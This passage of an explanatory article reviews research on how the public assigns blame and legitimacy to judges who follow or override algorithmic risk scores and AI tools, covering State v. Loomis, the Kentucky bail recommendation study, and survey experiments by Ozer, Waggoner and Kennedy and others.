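# How the Public Judges Judges Who Consult, Follow or Override Algorithmic Advice

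## How do judges come to have algorithmic advice, and how is public reaction to it measured?

Algorithmic advice in a courtroom is a score, recommendation or draft that software produces for a judge who keeps the power to decide. In criminal cases it has mostly meant risk assessment, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Judges have recently also begun to use chatbots and research tools that write text. A growing body of research, most of it survey experiments, examines whom people blame when a case ends badly, what they think of a judge who consults software, and whether they still regard the court as fair.

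A hypothetical bail case can illustrate most of the factors these studies vary. A man arrested for burglary comes before a judge, who must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. His file includes a risk score of 8 out of 10 and a recommendation to detain him. The judge hears that he has a steady job, thinks the score is too harsh and releases him. Two months later, the police arrest him for robbery.

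This judge overrode (decided against) the advice. Jailing the man would have meant following it. Varying the advice, the decision and how the defendant would behave if free gives eight cases.

| Advice | Judge's decision | Defendant would reoffend or miss court if free | Defendant would do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Releases (follows) | Bad outcome, visible | Good outcome |
| Release | Detains (overrides) | Good outcome, though nobody sees the harm prevented | Bad outcome, usually unseen |
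| Detain | Releases (overrides) | Bad outcome, visible (the case above) | Good outcome |
| Detain | Detains (follows) | Good outcome, though nobody sees the harm prevented | Bad outcome, usually unseen |

A judge's mistake is much easier for the public to see when the judge releases a defendant against algorithmic advice than when the judge detains one against it. A released defendant who reoffends leaves a victim, an arrest record and perhaps a headline. A detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has no chance to show it, so although that defendant may lose a job or a home, no later event proves the judge wrong.

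"Bad" here means bad in hindsight. If a judge releases ten defendants who each have a one in ten chance of reoffending, one of them probably will, but releasing that defendant was no more of a mistake than releasing the other nine.

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) told participants whether each defendant reoffended within two years, including defendants denied bail, for whom this would be unknown in real life. Participants still assigned more causal responsibility and blame when the defendant got bail. They rated an adviser in one experiment and a decision-maker in the other, so this is only indirect evidence about judges who receive advice. It does suggest that the greater blame for release is not entirely due to mistaken releases being easier to see than mistaken detentions.

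### Risk scores

The two best-known American risk instruments are COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by the company Equivant, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, reports that most risk instruments now in use rest on old actuarial statistics rather than machine learning. The PSA adds up points for nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to several predictors, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum.

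These tools use recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge has those too, along with unrecorded information such as a show of remorse. But poor sleep, or an impression of the defendant's manner that predicts nothing, can also affect the judge's decision. An override may therefore reflect better information or only noise, and an outsider can seldom tell which.

Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn a score into a recommendation. Lima and colleagues used real COMPAS scores and labelled 1 to 5 "grant bail" and 6 to 10 "deny bail". A lower cut-off would flag more of the people who go on to offend, but also more of those who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call the choice normative, because advice to "detain" reflects both an estimate of risk and somebody's view of how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one crime.

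The estimates are useful but far from certain. Researchers usually grade them by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly picked defendant who did reoffend (or miss court) had a higher score than a randomly picked defendant who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, with values from 0.64 to 0.73. This means the tools give the wrong defendant the higher score in 27 to 36 of every hundred such pairs, so when judges override a tool, as they often do, the estimate they reject may be wrong.

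The leading American case on these tools is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A trial judge who referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS score had sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret and he could not challenge it. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

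The court also required written warnings in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The report must tell the judge that:

- the company has treated its method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors;
- the scores come from group data and identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
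- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers built it to help corrections departments with decisions after sentencing, not to help judges set the sentence.

*Loomis* concerned sentencing and binds only Wisconsin courts, but it states the official theory of algorithmic advice fairly clearly: the judge reads the score and the reasons to doubt it, and still makes the decision. The ruling is not evidence that the public believes judges work this way.

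### Generative AI

Risk tools are predictive AI, the term Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) use in *JudgeGPT* for systems that find patterns in past data and use them to classify or forecast. Generative AI produces new text. A judge can use it to summarize a long filing, compare legal arguments, look for inconsistencies in a witness's testimony, prepare questions for an expert or draft part of an opinion. Its typical fault is the hallucination, a plausible but false passage or citation.

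How judges get algorithmic advice depends on the country. According to Ferrari and colleagues, Brazilian judges each close over 2,000 cases a year on average, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day, and courts have built their own systems to cope. Rio de Janeiro's state court calls its system Assis. Chinese courts have software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments. American courts have no comparable central programme, and much of the use there comes from judges and clerks trying commercial products.

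The best count of AI use by American judges comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). In December 2025 they emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the courts they studied, and 112 answered. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed tools, such as ChatGPT or Westlaw's AI-assisted research, in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

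When a later question asked what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of them had just reported using a listed tool, including three who used one weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest an oversight or very light use. Some judges may also not count an AI feature inside a familiar legal database as "using AI", in which case the public and the judges may mean different things by the phrase.

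Legal research was the most common use of AI among the federal judges surveyed (30.0%), followed by document review (15.5%). Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, while 4.5% used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". Most of what federal judges report is therefore help with reading and searching rather than recommendations on how to rule. The survey's list of tools also included no risk assessments, so the survey doesn't show how many judges see risk scores.

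Judges can also receive AI output indirectly, through their staff. Nearly 40% of the judges reported that others in their chambers, such as law clerks, used AI for legal research, and a few did not know whether their staff did. One in five formally prohibited it in chambers, and about one in four had no official policy. The parties would seldom learn about any of this unless the judge disclosed it.

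These figures are uncertain. The legal news site LawNext reports a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which covers only random sampling error. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to respond, or judges who use it may have preferred not to say so.

Newer evidence suggests wider use, though none of it is as carefully sampled. In March 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that federal judges were increasingly exploring generative AI tools for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge had used such a tool during a hearing to research a point that came up. For state courts, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), an August survey run with the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), found that about half of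 judges and law clerks used AI for legal research. The survey's 116 respondents came from every kind of court job, so only some were judges, and Thomson Reuters sells legal AI products.

NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in late 2025. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, several of them said they treat generative AI like a judicial intern and give it only questions whose general answer they already know. This is a much more modest role than the software has in some of the experiments on public reaction.

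### What the studies measure

A participant who calls a judge "responsible" for a robbery could mean several things. Lima and colleagues distinguished eight meanings and wrote a statement for each, which participants rated from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The following meanings matter most for judges and their advisers.

Causal responsibility is the claim that an agent's action brought about the result, without any criticism of the agent. The sample statement is that the agent's "decision led to the prevention of the re-offense". Blame is moral criticism of an agent for a bad outcome, measured by the statement that the agent "should be blamed for the violation of the rights of the defendant". Answerability is the expectation that an agent give reasons, as in "should justify their advice". People can demand reasons from a judge they do not blame. Liability, the duty to pay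 for harm, had its own item, that the agent "should compensate those harmed by the re-offense".

Participants distinguished between some of these kinds of responsibility. Ratings of cause, blame, praise and liability tended to rise and fall together, but answerability did not group with them or with the statements about an agent's tasks and authority. When researchers ask only "how responsible is the judge?", they cannot tell which kind of responsibility participants had in mind.

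Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision was made, whether or not one likes the result. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, measured it by asking "How fair do you believe the judge's decision-making process was?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a judge or court has the right to decide and that people should obey. The same study's items for it include the question "How legitimate do you believe the judge's decision-making process was?" and the statement "Judges are fair and impartial".

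Of those last two items, the question is about one judge in one case and the statement is about judges in general. Political scientists distinguish specific support, which is approval of what a court has just done, from diffuse support, which is a lasting willingness to accept its authority even after rulings one dislikes. Someone can think a bail decision is disgraceful and still believe that courts should decide bail. Fine and colleagues make the same distinction when they define institutional legitimacy as support for the judiciary's authority whatever the outcome of individual cases, but their scales partly blur it. Their procedural justice score, for example, combines the question about the judge in the story with three statements about judges in general, including that judges "seldom consider the views of all sides". A short story can easily change what a reader thinks of the judge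 in it but is much less likely to change a settled opinion of judges, so a score that averages the two will probably understate the first effect and provide little information about the second.

### How a vignette experiment works

In a vignette experiment, people read a short story and rate it. The researcher writes several versions that differ in one detail and randomly assigns readers to them. This makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and attitude to courts, so any difference in their ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the changed detail.

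Fine and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,800 American adults, half of whom read about bail and half about sentencing. The judge in each case was one of three types: one who relied wholly on expertise, one who consulted an AI tool but also used expertise, and one who relied wholly on the tool. Those who read about the first type were the control group. Almost no federal judge admits to doing what the third type does, which matters when interpreting its low ratings. The sample was one third Black, one third Hispanic and one third White, which suits comparisons between these groups but makes the overall average a poor estimate of American opinion.

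Lima and colleagues instead used 100 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. They showed each of about 200 participants eight defendants, four with advice from an AI program and four with advice from a human judge. Comparing each participant's responses to both kinds of advice requires fewer people, but seeing both may reveal what the researchers are comparing. The judge followed the advice in every story, so the experiment covers only the "follows" rows of the table above. A second experiment replaced the judge with the AI program.

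The choice of comparison group determines what a result can mean. Suppose one group reads about the judge in the burglary case, who overrode a recommendation to detain, and another reads about a judge who released the same man on a recommendation to release. He commits the robbery in both stories. If readers blame the first judge more, they may be punishing the override or excusing the judge who followed the advice. Only a third group, whose judge had no advice, can separate these explanations. Lima and colleagues compare software with a human adviser, which tests whether it matters who gave the advice.

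To compare results across different rating scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual answers around the average. The legitimacy ratings of Fine and colleagues make a convenient example. Judges relying on expertise averaged 3.32 with a standard deviation of 0.41, and judges combining expertise with AI averaged 3.24 with a standard deviation of 0.40. Pooling the two spreads gives about 0.405, and so

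d = (3.32 − 3.24) / 0.405 ≈ 0.20.

By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that a random reader from the expertise group gives a higher rating than a random reader from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The gap is still statistically significant (p < 0.001), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so big. With about 600 people in each group, even slight differences are statistically significant.

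The number of points a given d represents also depends on how much answers vary. On this legitimacy measure, where answers cluster tightly, a d of 0.20 is less than a tenth of a point out of five. On a blame question where readers disagree more, with a standard deviation of 1.5, it would be 0.3 points.

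## Why was algorithmic advice expected to shield judges who follow it and expose those who override it?

The judge in the burglary case released a man with a risk score of 8 out of 10, and the man then committed a robbery. The law professor Harry Surden described almost the same situation in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2019). Because the score is in the record, if a judge releases a high-scoring defendant who goes on to commit a crime, critics can point to a seemingly precise prediction that the judge rejected. A judge who adopts the recommendation can cite the same score as a justification. Judges who worry about criticism therefore have a reason to adopt the recommendation, whatever they think of the defendant.

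Surden objects to this partly because the number looks more exact than it is. A score of 8 out of 10 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending, though many people would probably read it that way. Another reason is that accountability shifts from the judge to the system and, because private companies build many of these tools, from the public sector to the private sector.

According to this argument, when a decision ends badly, a judge who followed the advice should get less blame than a judge who had none (the shield), and a judge who overrode it should get more (exposure). Either prediction could hold without the other, because they require observers to believe different things.

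To blame a judge who overrides the score, observers need only think that the score was good information and that the judge lacked a good enough reason to reject it. They don't have to think that software can be responsible for anything. For the score to shield a judge who follows it, observers must also accept that a judge may rely on it, and that doing so excuses the judge or moves some of the blame to the tool or its makers.

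The difference between the two predictions matters because they would push judges in different directions. When the advice is to detain, following it is already safe for the judge, since mistaken detentions are seldom discovered. Exposure alone would push judges towards jail by making release riskier for them. When the advice is to release, following it can lead to a visible mistake, so a shield would make judges more willing to release. In Surden's example the score is high, so the judge would be wise to follow the advice even if the public gave no credit for doing so.

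### How observers arrive at blame

The most useful psychological account here is the path model of blame from *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014). In this model, observers notice that something has violated a norm, then ask whether an agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons and blame less if those reasons justify it. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity). These steps need not be slow or conscious.

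The judge in the burglary case meant to release the man but did not mean for anyone to be robbed. An observer judging the release will therefore ask about the judge's reasons, while one judging the robbery will ask about the judge's obligation and capacity to prevent it. Advice could affect most of these steps.

- **Cause.** If the judge followed a recommendation to release, the software and its makers become part of the story. But the judge still signed the order, and a second cause doesn't remove the first. Lima and colleagues used this step to explain why their participants blamed AI programs and humans about equally: they saw both as causes.
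- **Intention.** Advice changes little, because nobody thinks the judge wanted the robbery.
- **Reasons.** "A tested tool rated him low risk" may sound like a good reason to release someone. "He had a steady job" may sound like a poor one if the tool rated him high risk.
- **Obligation.** Judges have a duty to protect the public with or without a score. Observers may also think they have a duty to examine the case themselves, in which case following the advice is no excuse.
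- **Capacity.** The judge could always have jailed the man, so what matters is whether the judge could have seen the robbery coming. A low score makes that harder to argue and a high score makes it easier.

Malle and colleagues also distinguish blame from the judgment that an act is wrong. People can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but they are expected to have grounds, which the theory calls warrant, for blaming a person. This fits Surden's argument. When a release goes badly and there was no score, critics have to argue about what the judge should have noticed. If there was a score, critics can cite an 8, and the judge's defenders can cite a 2.

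However, the path model identifies only the questions observers ask. Their answers depend on what they think a judge's role is, so the model alone does not establish whether advice raises or lowers blame.

Some evidence from outside court supports both of Surden's predictions. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could give up some of their own pay to punish a decision-maker. They punished selfish behaviour less when it followed selfish advice and more when it went against prosocial advice. But the decision-makers held no office and had no duty to reach an independent view, and participants were punishing selfishness rather than an honest misjudgment of risk.

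### Why following might look worse

The public gives judges power so that they will use their own judgment. A judge who says "the software recommended it" after a robbery may sound like one who says "my clerk recommended it", as if the advice had replaced the judge's own assessment. On this view, judges who follow bad advice would be blamed more than if they had made the same mistake alone. Judges who override advice might receive little extra blame, since they have at least visibly made a decision.

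*Loomis* supports this expectation to some extent. If judges must give independent reasons for a sentence and read warnings about the score, "I relied on the score" is a weak defence by the court's own standard. The warnings also weaken the case against a judge who overrides the score, because they put reasons to doubt it in the record.

Whether observers think a judge has abdicated the decision depends on how they imagine the judge made it. A judge who studies the file for an hour and agrees with the software issues the same order as one who glances at the score and signs. Readers of a newspaper story about a robbery can seldom tell which happened, so they have to guess, already knowing that the decision turned out badly.

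It is also possible that people treat an algorithm much like any other expert adviser. Judges have long received recommendations from probation officers, and those are in the record too. If observers respond to expertise in general, a judge should get the same blame whether the advice came from software or from an officer. People who trust experts would blame a judge more for an override than people who distrust them, who might see it as common sense. On this view, advice could shield judges who follow it, expose those who override it, or do neither, but software would have no special effect.

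The selfishness experiment partly supports this view. Participants punished decision-makers equally whether an AI or a human had advised them. But when the advice was followed, they held human advisers more responsible than AI advisers, and held decision-makers less responsible if the adviser was human. If the same is true of judges, one who follows a probation officer's advice would be seen as slightly less responsible than one who follows a program's.

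The table compares each view's prediction with the blame a judge would get for the same bad outcome after deciding without advice.

| View | Judge followed the advice | Judge overrode the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Shield and exposure (Surden) | Less blame | More blame |
| Abdication | More blame | Little change, or less blame |
| Software as one more expert | Same as for following a human expert | Same as for overriding a human expert |

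Several of these predictions could be true at once. If half of observers excuse a judge for following the advice and the other half think the judge abdicated responsibility, average blame may not change. The survey experiments that test these predictions therefore need to measure both how much people blame the judge and why.

### Do judges expect cover?

Surden's argument is about incentives, so it can be right about how judges behave even if it is wrong about how the public reacts, because judges only have to believe that following a score will protect them.

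Blame-avoidance theory, which comes from political science, assumes that decision-makers care about escaping blame as well as about deciding well. One of its strategies is "passing the buck", or handing a difficult decision to somebody else who will take the consequences. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, add that the adviser has to be blamable, meaning that the manager's superiors respect the adviser, as they might a marketing expert or an AI with a good track record. A manager who followed a trainee's advice would get little protection from blame.

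In one study, experienced managers made a sales forecast after receiving advice from either a human expert or an AI. They concentrated on accuracy when they could not share responsibility with the adviser, and on sharing responsibility when they could. They preferred to share it with humans unless they found the algorithm socially competent, which the study measured by how easy it was to interact with. A points-based risk tool is not socially competent in any obvious sense, so this result suggests it would make a poor scapegoat. The result may not carry over to judges, however, because they answer to appeal courts, the press and sometimes voters rather than to a boss.

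More direct evidence comes from *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), which draws on interviews with 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American criminal courts. Several feared news coverage of a release that went wrong. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, that today's decision should not put them in tomorrow's paper. One judge admitted to using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do", meaning releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. The admission is fairly credible, because judges have little reason to invent a habit that makes them look evasive.

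The same judges set scores aside when they preferred a different decision. Esthappan watched one detain a man with a low score, telling the court that it mattered more that he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Esthappan concludes that judges face political risk if they release someone against a score and that person is rearrested, but face none for overriding a score to be harsher. This fits with mistaken releases being more visible than mistaken detentions. A recommendation to release therefore offers political protection to judges who want to release someone, but puts little pressure on other judges to do so.

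### The Kentucky study

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides the best evidence that recommendations change what judges do. Most studies of risk tools cannot separate the effect of a prediction ("moderate risk") from the effect of a recommendation ("release him") because courts usually introduce both together, but Kentucky introduced them separately.

Pretrial officers there scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist, then phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The officers could tell the judge the defendant's risk level, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the score. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same. A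 judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

This law should have changed nothing if recommendations only inform judges, because a judge who knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing new from a recommendation that followed automatically from it. If recommendations make mistakes less harmful to the judge, lenient bail should have become more common, but only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

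Albright's model makes the second possibility precise. It assumes that a judge's only costs are damage to reputation. The judge sets money bail when

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct,

where the left side is the expected cost of money bail, the right side is the expected cost of lenient bail, and misconduct means being rearrested or missing court. Suppose that money bail leads to detention half the time, and that a detention costs the judge 1 unit of reputation and misconduct after lenient bail costs 5. (These numbers are invented.) Money bail then has an expected cost of 0.5, so the judge demands money from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to release cuts the cost of misconduct from 5 to 3, the cut-off rises to about 17%. Defendants between 10% and 17% now get lenient bail, although the judge's estimate of their risk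 is unchanged.

Using about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones before and after the law. The rate of lenient bail for the low- and moderate-risk group rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50% from a base of 31%.

The second comparison covered defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is hardly safer than one with 14, but only the defendant with 13 got the recommendation. After the law, the rate of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the line than just above it. Some of that gap came from the "high risk" label and from differences in criminal record, which had already produced a gap of 6.5 percentage points before the law. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, a rise of about 40% relative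 to the 16% of defendants just above the line who got lenient bail.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation's estimated effect in marginal cases is 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%. Albright's earlier slides put the increase at about 50%, but the paper now gives that figure only for low- and moderate-risk cases as a whole, before this adjustment.

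As a further check, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a tool to tell them that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 points, so the recommendation clearly did more than inform them. Even so, the figures imply that judges still demanded money from roughly half of the defendants for whom the law recommended lenient bail.

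It is less certain that these results arose because judges expected cover. As evidence, Albright cites reports of New York judges saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But the Kentucky recommendation came from the state legislature. Some judges may have followed it because they thought legislators were entitled to set bail policy, and others because agreeing was easier than giving a reason for departing from it. Either motive would increase lenient bail even if no judge thought about blame. Albright's wording has also become more cautious. An earlier abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* referred to "reputational cover", while the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers only to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

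The study also tests only half of Surden's argument. Kentucky never recommended detention, so judges there could not face exposure for releasing someone against such advice. Albright offers anecdotes about exposure, including one about a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The crime would probably have caused outrage without any assessment, so the case shows that critics will use a score but not that the score added to the blame.

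The Kentucky data also don't measure public blame. They record what judges decided, and the damage to judges' reputations is an assumption of the model. The bail figures would look the same if judges were wrong to expect that following the advice would protect them from blame. Finding out whether it would requires asking members of the public what they think of the judge, although a judge may care less about the average person's opinion than about that of one newspaper editor or the next election opponent.

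## Is a judge blamed less for following an algorithm, or more for overriding it, when the decision ends badly?

When a decision ends badly, a judge who followed an algorithm does not seem to be blamed less for it, and may be blamed slightly more. Overriding an algorithm may also raise blame slightly, but apparently by no more than following one does. Most of the evidence comes from a single paper, *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024), which reports two survey experiments about a judge whose decision to release someone ends in a death. The scenario closely resembles Surden's example, although the researchers had not seen it when they designed the study.

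### One story in seven versions

In every version of the story, a judge sentences a repeat drunk driver to probation instead of prison. The driver then causes another drunk-driving accident, which kills a pedestrian. The researchers developed the story with a law enforcement professional who had spent more than 20 years evaluating defendants for judges.

In the control version, the judge decides without advice. In the other six, the judge gets advice from an algorithm "designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts", from an experienced probation officer, or from both. The advice is either probation, which the judge follows, or imprisonment, which the judge overrides. Each participant read one version and rated how much blame the actors in it deserved, from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal").

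Comparison with the control group can show whether following the algorithm reduces blame or overriding it increases blame. The probation officer's advice is included to test whether the algorithm has any effect that human advice does not.

Ozer and colleagues publicly registered three predictions before they looked at any results:

- Following the algorithm would lower blame, and overriding it would raise blame.
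- Following the algorithm would lower blame about as much as following a trained official.
- Following both together would lower blame the most.

The third prediction came from earlier work by two of the researchers, who had found that people trust an expert and a computer together more than either alone.

The first experiment pooled two American samples. In June 2021, 1,500 people took the survey through Lucid, a company that supplies survey respondents matched to the census, and 923 passed the attention checks. The researchers had planned this sample as a pilot, but they soon won a place on a larger academic survey and delayed their analysis until they had its 1,842 respondents too. Results did not differ significantly between the samples. The combined sample was 2,765 people, or roughly 400 per version if the groups were about equal.

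### Blame rose whatever the judge did

The researchers rescaled the blame ratings from a ten-point scale to a range of 0 to 1. One point in the table below is a hundredth of that range, so 9 points are about 0.8 of a step on the original scale.

| Adviser | Advice | Judge | Blame on the judge, compared with deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Probation | Follows | 9 points higher |
| Algorithm | Prison | Overrides | About 6 points higher |
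| Probation officer | Probation | Follows | Between 5.3 and 9 points higher |
| Probation officer | Prison | Overrides | Between 5.3 and 9 points higher |
| Both | Probation | Follows | 5.3 points higher |
| Both | Prison | Overrides | Between 5.3 and 9 points higher |

These differences are small, with Cohen's d ranging from 0.16 to 0.28. Even at 0.28, a random reader who read about a judge following the algorithm would assign the judge more blame than a random reader in the control group would only about 58% of the time.

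Following the algorithm produced the largest rise in blame of the six, contrary to the shield prediction that it would lower blame. Overriding the algorithm also raised blame, which fits the exposure prediction, but following raised it at least as much, so the rise is unlikely to be a penalty for overriding. Blame also rose when a probation officer was added to the algorithm, although it rose least when the judge followed both.

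Ozer and colleagues also found no significant differences in blame between judges advised by the algorithm, the officer or both. This is roughly what one would expect if people regard software as one more expert, and it means that dislike of algorithms alone does not explain the result.

Participants blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but they didn't take that blame off the judge. Surden's concern about accountability shifting from judge to system assumes that the total amount of blame is fixed, so that any blame placed on the system is taken off the judge. The participants seem to have treated the total as something they could increase.

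The extra blame had no detectable effect on whether participants would vote for the judge. Real judges may worry more about voters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges facing competitive partisan elections, reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterward. They may have feared an opponent's advertisement about one case, which is a different threat from the opinion of an average person reading about it. Or they may just have wanted to look tough, since following the recommendation meant detaining these defendants.

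Participants' gender, age, race and education made no detectable difference to how they responded to the advice, but their politics made a small difference. The more strongly they identified with the Republican Party, the more they blamed a judge who had the algorithm's advice compared with one who didn't, by an estimated 4 points when the judge followed the advice and 3 when the judge overrode it. Because the two estimates are similar, the pattern doesn't seem to reflect a partisan view about deferring to software.

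Trust in algorithms may matter more. Greater trust lowered the blame for following the algorithm by an estimated 11 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 23 points lower to 0.4 points higher. This narrowly misses statistical significance, but it is the only result in the first experiment suggesting that following an algorithm protects a judge from blame. Perhaps it does so only among people who already trust algorithms.

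### Trust in experts divides opinion about overrides

The researchers had not expected these results, so they ran a second experiment in March 2022 with 1,423 new respondents. It used the same story but only the three versions in which the judge decides alone, follows the algorithm or overrides it. Dropping the probation officer put more people in each group and made it easier to study why they assigned blame as they did.

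Blame again rose slightly when the judge received advice, whether the judge followed or overrode it, but both increases were smaller than before and neither was statistically significant. The difference between following and overriding was not significant either.

An average close to zero can mean that nobody cares, or that people care in opposite directions. To find out which, Ozer and colleagues tested for moderation, in this case whether participants' trust in experts changed the strength or direction of the treatment's effect on them. They measured trust by asking about seven types of expert. For each version of the story, they estimated how much blame rose or fell as trust increased, then compared the slopes.

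When the judge decided alone, trust in experts made almost no difference to blame. When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge followed the algorithm, the most trusting blamed the judge about 17% less than the least trusting, though the link between trust and blame was not statistically significant in that group.

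Some people do blame a judge more for overriding an algorithm, as Surden expected, but they were a minority. Overriding drew more blame than deciding alone only among participants with the highest levels of trust. The rest apparently thought it reasonable for a judge to reject an expert system, even after a death. Overriding still raised average blame slightly, which could happen if a fairly small group of very trusting participants pulled the average up.

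The blame a judge risks would then depend on the audience. An override that bothers few people in a county could still anger those with the most influence over the judge's career, if they think highly of expert advice. The experiment did not test this, and it sampled the general public rather than editors, prosecutors or appeal judges. The researchers also could not assign trust in experts at random, as they did the judge's behaviour. People who trust experts differ from others in many ways, and another of these differences might explain part of the result, although the analysis adjusted for several of them.

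### Following as abdication

Why would following advice increase blame at all? The second experiment tested two explanations.

One possible explanation was that people may think a judge with a sophisticated tool ought to get the answer right, and so be harsher about a mistake. Participants who expected more accuracy did blame the judge more. But reading that the judge had followed an algorithm did not significantly change how much accuracy participants expected, and those who read about an override expected less. Expectations therefore don't explain the effect of advice on blame.

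To test the other explanation, abdication, Ozer and colleagues asked whether the decision had reflected the judge's evaluation or the adviser's, and whose it should have reflected. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate belief.

The analysis has two steps. The first estimates how much following the algorithm changes the belief, here the view that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. The second estimates how much that belief changes blame when participants read the same version of the story. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

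indirect effect = (effect of following on the belief) × (effect of the belief on blame).

If following the algorithm raised the belief by 0.1 and each full unit of belief raised blame by 0.2, for example, the indirect effect would be 0.02, or 2 points of blame. (These inputs are invented.)

The estimate was 0.017, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.030. When the judge had followed the algorithm, participants were more likely to think the judge should have relied on personal judgment, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. According to the researchers, this belief accounts for about 66% of the effect of following on blame. Neither question about the judge's role helped explain blame for overriding. That makes sense, because a judge who rejects the advice has not handed over the decision.

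Participants' comments were consistent with this. They regularly wrote that judges should use their own judgment, and one explained that "they hold the office".

The 66% is a share of a small effect. If 0.017 is 66% of the total, the total is only about 0.026, or 2.6 points out of a hundred, which the experiment could not distinguish from zero. The abdication route therefore accounts for about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of a step on the ten-point scale. This is better evidence that some readers think this way than that a judge is harmed much by it.

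It is also unclear whether the belief leads to blame or the reverse. The researchers randomly assigned the story but not the belief, and they asked about the belief after participants knew about the pedestrian's death. Someone who already blames the judge may look for a reason and decide that the judge should have thought harder. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge some hindsight bias, note that critics consider mediation analysis vulnerable to outside factors that influence both belief and blame, and report signs that their estimates are not very robust.

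Abdication also can't explain all of the first experiment's results, because blame rose for judges who overrode the advice too. Either overriding raises blame for a separate reason, or something common to all six advice versions raises it.

The wording of the stories is one possible explanation for the small rises in blame. Ozer and colleagues caution that the need to keep each story clear and realistic made the advice versions differ from the control version in more than the advice. In the control story, the judge only grants probation. The others add an adviser, a recommendation and a judge who agrees or disagrees, which may make the decision seem more deliberate or remind readers that the judge had a choice. Either effect would raise blame in all six versions, as happened. If the wording caused the rises, they are weak evidence about the effect of advice, though they would still not support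 the shield prediction.

### How firmly the results rule out a shield

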